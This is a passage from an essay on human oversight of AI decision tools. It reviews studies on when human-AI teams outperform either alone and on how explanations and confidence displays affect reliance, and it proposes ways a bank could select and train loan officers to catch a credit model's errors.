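People do sometimes catch errors. Green acknowledges a study of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study also rejected more bad advice than their less experienced colleagues did. These results are a reason to study which overseers succeed and why, and Green's demand for evidence would require that anyway.

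Another reply is that an override isn't necessarily a failure of judgment. A judge who detains more defendants than the algorithm recommends may consider a crime on release worse than an unnecessary detention. In signal detection terms, the judge has a different threshold, not lower sensitivity. But a different threshold doesn't excuse treating defendants with the same score differently because of their race.

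People may also want a human to answer for a decision, even if this doesn't make the decision more accurate. The ski instructor could explain his winters to a loan officer. Green worries that such arrangements shift blame from the leaders who chose the system to frontline workers with little power over it. A bank could reduce this problem by giving the officer real authority and making the executives who bought the system answer for its record.

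### When people add something

How much an overseer adds depends heavily on whether she is better at the task than the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people, the AI and the two together performed. The paper gives differences in performance in Hedges' g, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

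People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. The 0.64 may be somewhat too high, because the researchers found signs that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published.

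One team ran the same experiment on different tasks. The AI alone was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People got 55% of the reviews right alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. They got 81% of the birds right alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI did alone.

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so its accuracy can't explain this difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The AI's mistakes about birds may also just have been easier to see.

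The participants in the 106 experiments included doctors, students and online workers. The type of participant made no significant difference to how well the human-AI combinations performed, but this is weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter, because experts and novices usually took part in different experiments with different tasks. Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence also made no significant difference on average.

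In more than 95% of the combinations, a person, like the loan officer, made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so this division of labor could have helped or hurt.

AI has improved greatly since these experiments, so more overseers are now less accurate than the AI they oversee, as the people reading hotel reviews were. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that an organization might still want a person who prevents rare but terrible mistakes, even when the AI is more accurate on average.

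### What to show an overseer, and when

An overseer who decides before she sees the AI's answer has to think about the case herself. The first of three studies in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used this order. Twenty-seven master's students chose the missing panel in visual patterns. They answered first, and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation.

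Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, while their confidence hardly changed (3.66 before and 3.61 after, on a scale of 1 to 5). The explanation then made them more confident (3.81) but not more accurate (48.8%).

Participants were less likely to change their first answers when they were confident in them. When the AI disagreed, they adopted its answer 82% of the time if their confidence rating was the lowest possible, but only 36% of the time if it was the highest. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer could therefore protect good judgments, but it could also entrench bad ones, as it may have for the national security forecasters.

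The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show whether deciding before seeing that answer helped. The trial in which doctors and an AI assessed cases independently had promising results with experts, but the AI also wrote a synthesis for them, so we can't attribute the results to the order alone.

The other two studies compared different kinds of support. In one, 100 students in five groups of 20 each attempted ten difficult visual puzzles. The AI was right on six of the ten. Students without AI got 24.6% right, and the groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding an explanation, a heat map or the probability the AI gave to each option made no reliable difference compared with showing only its answer. Copying the AI on every puzzle would have scored 60%, about the same as the best group.

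In the third study, 80 students each answered ten logic questions from the Law School Admission Test with help from ChatGPT-5, which again got six right. The table shows how often each group of 20 accepted ChatGPT-5's right answers, and how often they found the right answer when ChatGPT-5 was wrong.

| What students saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
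| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The probabilities seem to have made students more cautious, since they accepted fewer right answers and corrected more wrong ones. With the AI-written explanations, students accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, so the explanations apparently helped them tell the two apart. The explanations had a large effect on accuracy. If we picked one student who saw them and one from any other group, the first would be 70 to 74 percentage points more likely than the second to have the higher score.

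The improvement in correcting errors is less certain. The paper reports identical test statistics for error correction and overall accuracy, so one set may be a copying mistake. Even the best group corrected no more than half of the AI's errors. All participants in the three studies were university students with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so the studies don't show how experts would respond in their own fields.

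Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, while people have to translate an explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes. People can also check a logical argument against the question in front of them. That might explain why these explanations helped when the longer ones in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments didn't. If so, the loan officer would benefit more from "no income from May to November", which she can compare with the bank statements, than from "high-risk profile". But a reason she can check may not be the one that led the system to its recommendation, and people are poor at tracing what influenced a model's reasoning text.

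Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers in the visual puzzle study would have been if a rule had decided when to use the AI. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its preferred option was far ahead of the next, and otherwise kept the student's. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students whose answers the calculation used. The rule is promising, but nobody has yet tried it on new participants in this task.

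### Learning from an overcautious AI

Overseers also need to know how far to trust their own judgment. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 online novices estimated how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They made 100 estimates with feedback on the right answer, then 100 more, seeing an AI's prediction after each one. Finally, they made estimates without the AI or feedback.

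The AI was about 94% accurate. Three groups of 100 people saw its predictions in different forms. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only the labels "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the cautious version improved calibration. In that group, average miscalibration, the same part of the Brier score as before, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while it barely changed in the other groups. The improvement was 0.026 greater than with the corrected probabilities (95% credible interval 0.013 to 0.039). But these participants didn't become better than the others at telling blasts from other cells. They had learned to give less extreme estimates in general but hadn't learned to recognize which cells were difficult.

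This could help an overseer who is too sure of herself, but it might make a hesitant one worse. The experiment measured judgments about cells rather than about the AI, lasted a single session and included no trained experts. The result also doesn't justify secretly understating an AI's confidence, which the paper explicitly rules out. An organization could use a cautious display openly in training and show accurate probabilities during real work.

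### Choosing and training overseers

These experiments test parts of oversight over short periods. The options below are still proposals, although some build on methods researchers have tested.

A bank could choose overseers by how well they detect errors instead of by their credentials. It could give candidates old applications with a mix of right and wrong recommendations, and compare how often they overruled each kind. If all the recommendations were wrong, the bank would end up hiring the most suspicious candidates.

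Credentials are only a rough guide, since some radiologists in the X-ray experiment got both badly advised cases right and others got both wrong. But two cases are far too few to rank individuals. If an officer detects 60% of errors in the long run, her score on a test with 10 errors could easily be between 30% and 90%. With 100 errors, it would usually be between 50% and 70%.

The bank would also need to know the right answers, which is difficult because it never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It would have to repeat the test when it changed systems, since a new one may make different mistakes. The AI Act allows such tests because it leaves deployers free to organize their own oversight.

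These studies also did not test pairing a technical expert with a subject expert. The technical expert could find that the system's recommendation changes when the same yearly income arrives in different months, and the loan officer would know whether the timing matters for a ski instructor. However, each might assume the other had checked. The EU's rule for biometric identification requires two competent people but not two kinds of expertise. A useful trial would compare mixed pairs with pairs of loan officers, to separate the benefit of different knowledge from the benefit of a second person.

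A third proposal is to plant errors in overseers' ordinary work and regularly tell them which ones they missed. Researchers have used planted errors to measure how doctors respond to bad advice, but that doesn't show that the method can train people. The evidence on feedback is mixed. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites earlier studies in which telling people the right answer after each judgment didn't improve their calibration. Its own participants became about 3 or 4 percentage points more accurate over the experiment, but every group received feedback, so it's unclear whether feedback caused the improvement. The planted errors would have to resemble the system's real ones, and the bank would have to remove them before they affected an applicant.

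Finally, the bank could ask officers to predict what the system will do instead of asking whether it understands. Researchers have tested this as a way to measure people's judgments, but not as a way to improve oversight. An officer might predict whether the system would still reject the ski instructor if he earned the same amount in twelve equal payments, and then run that version. If she believes the system understands seasonal work, she should expect the same recommendation. If it approves him instead, she has learned that it penalizes uneven income, so she should reopen the fruit pickers' applications.
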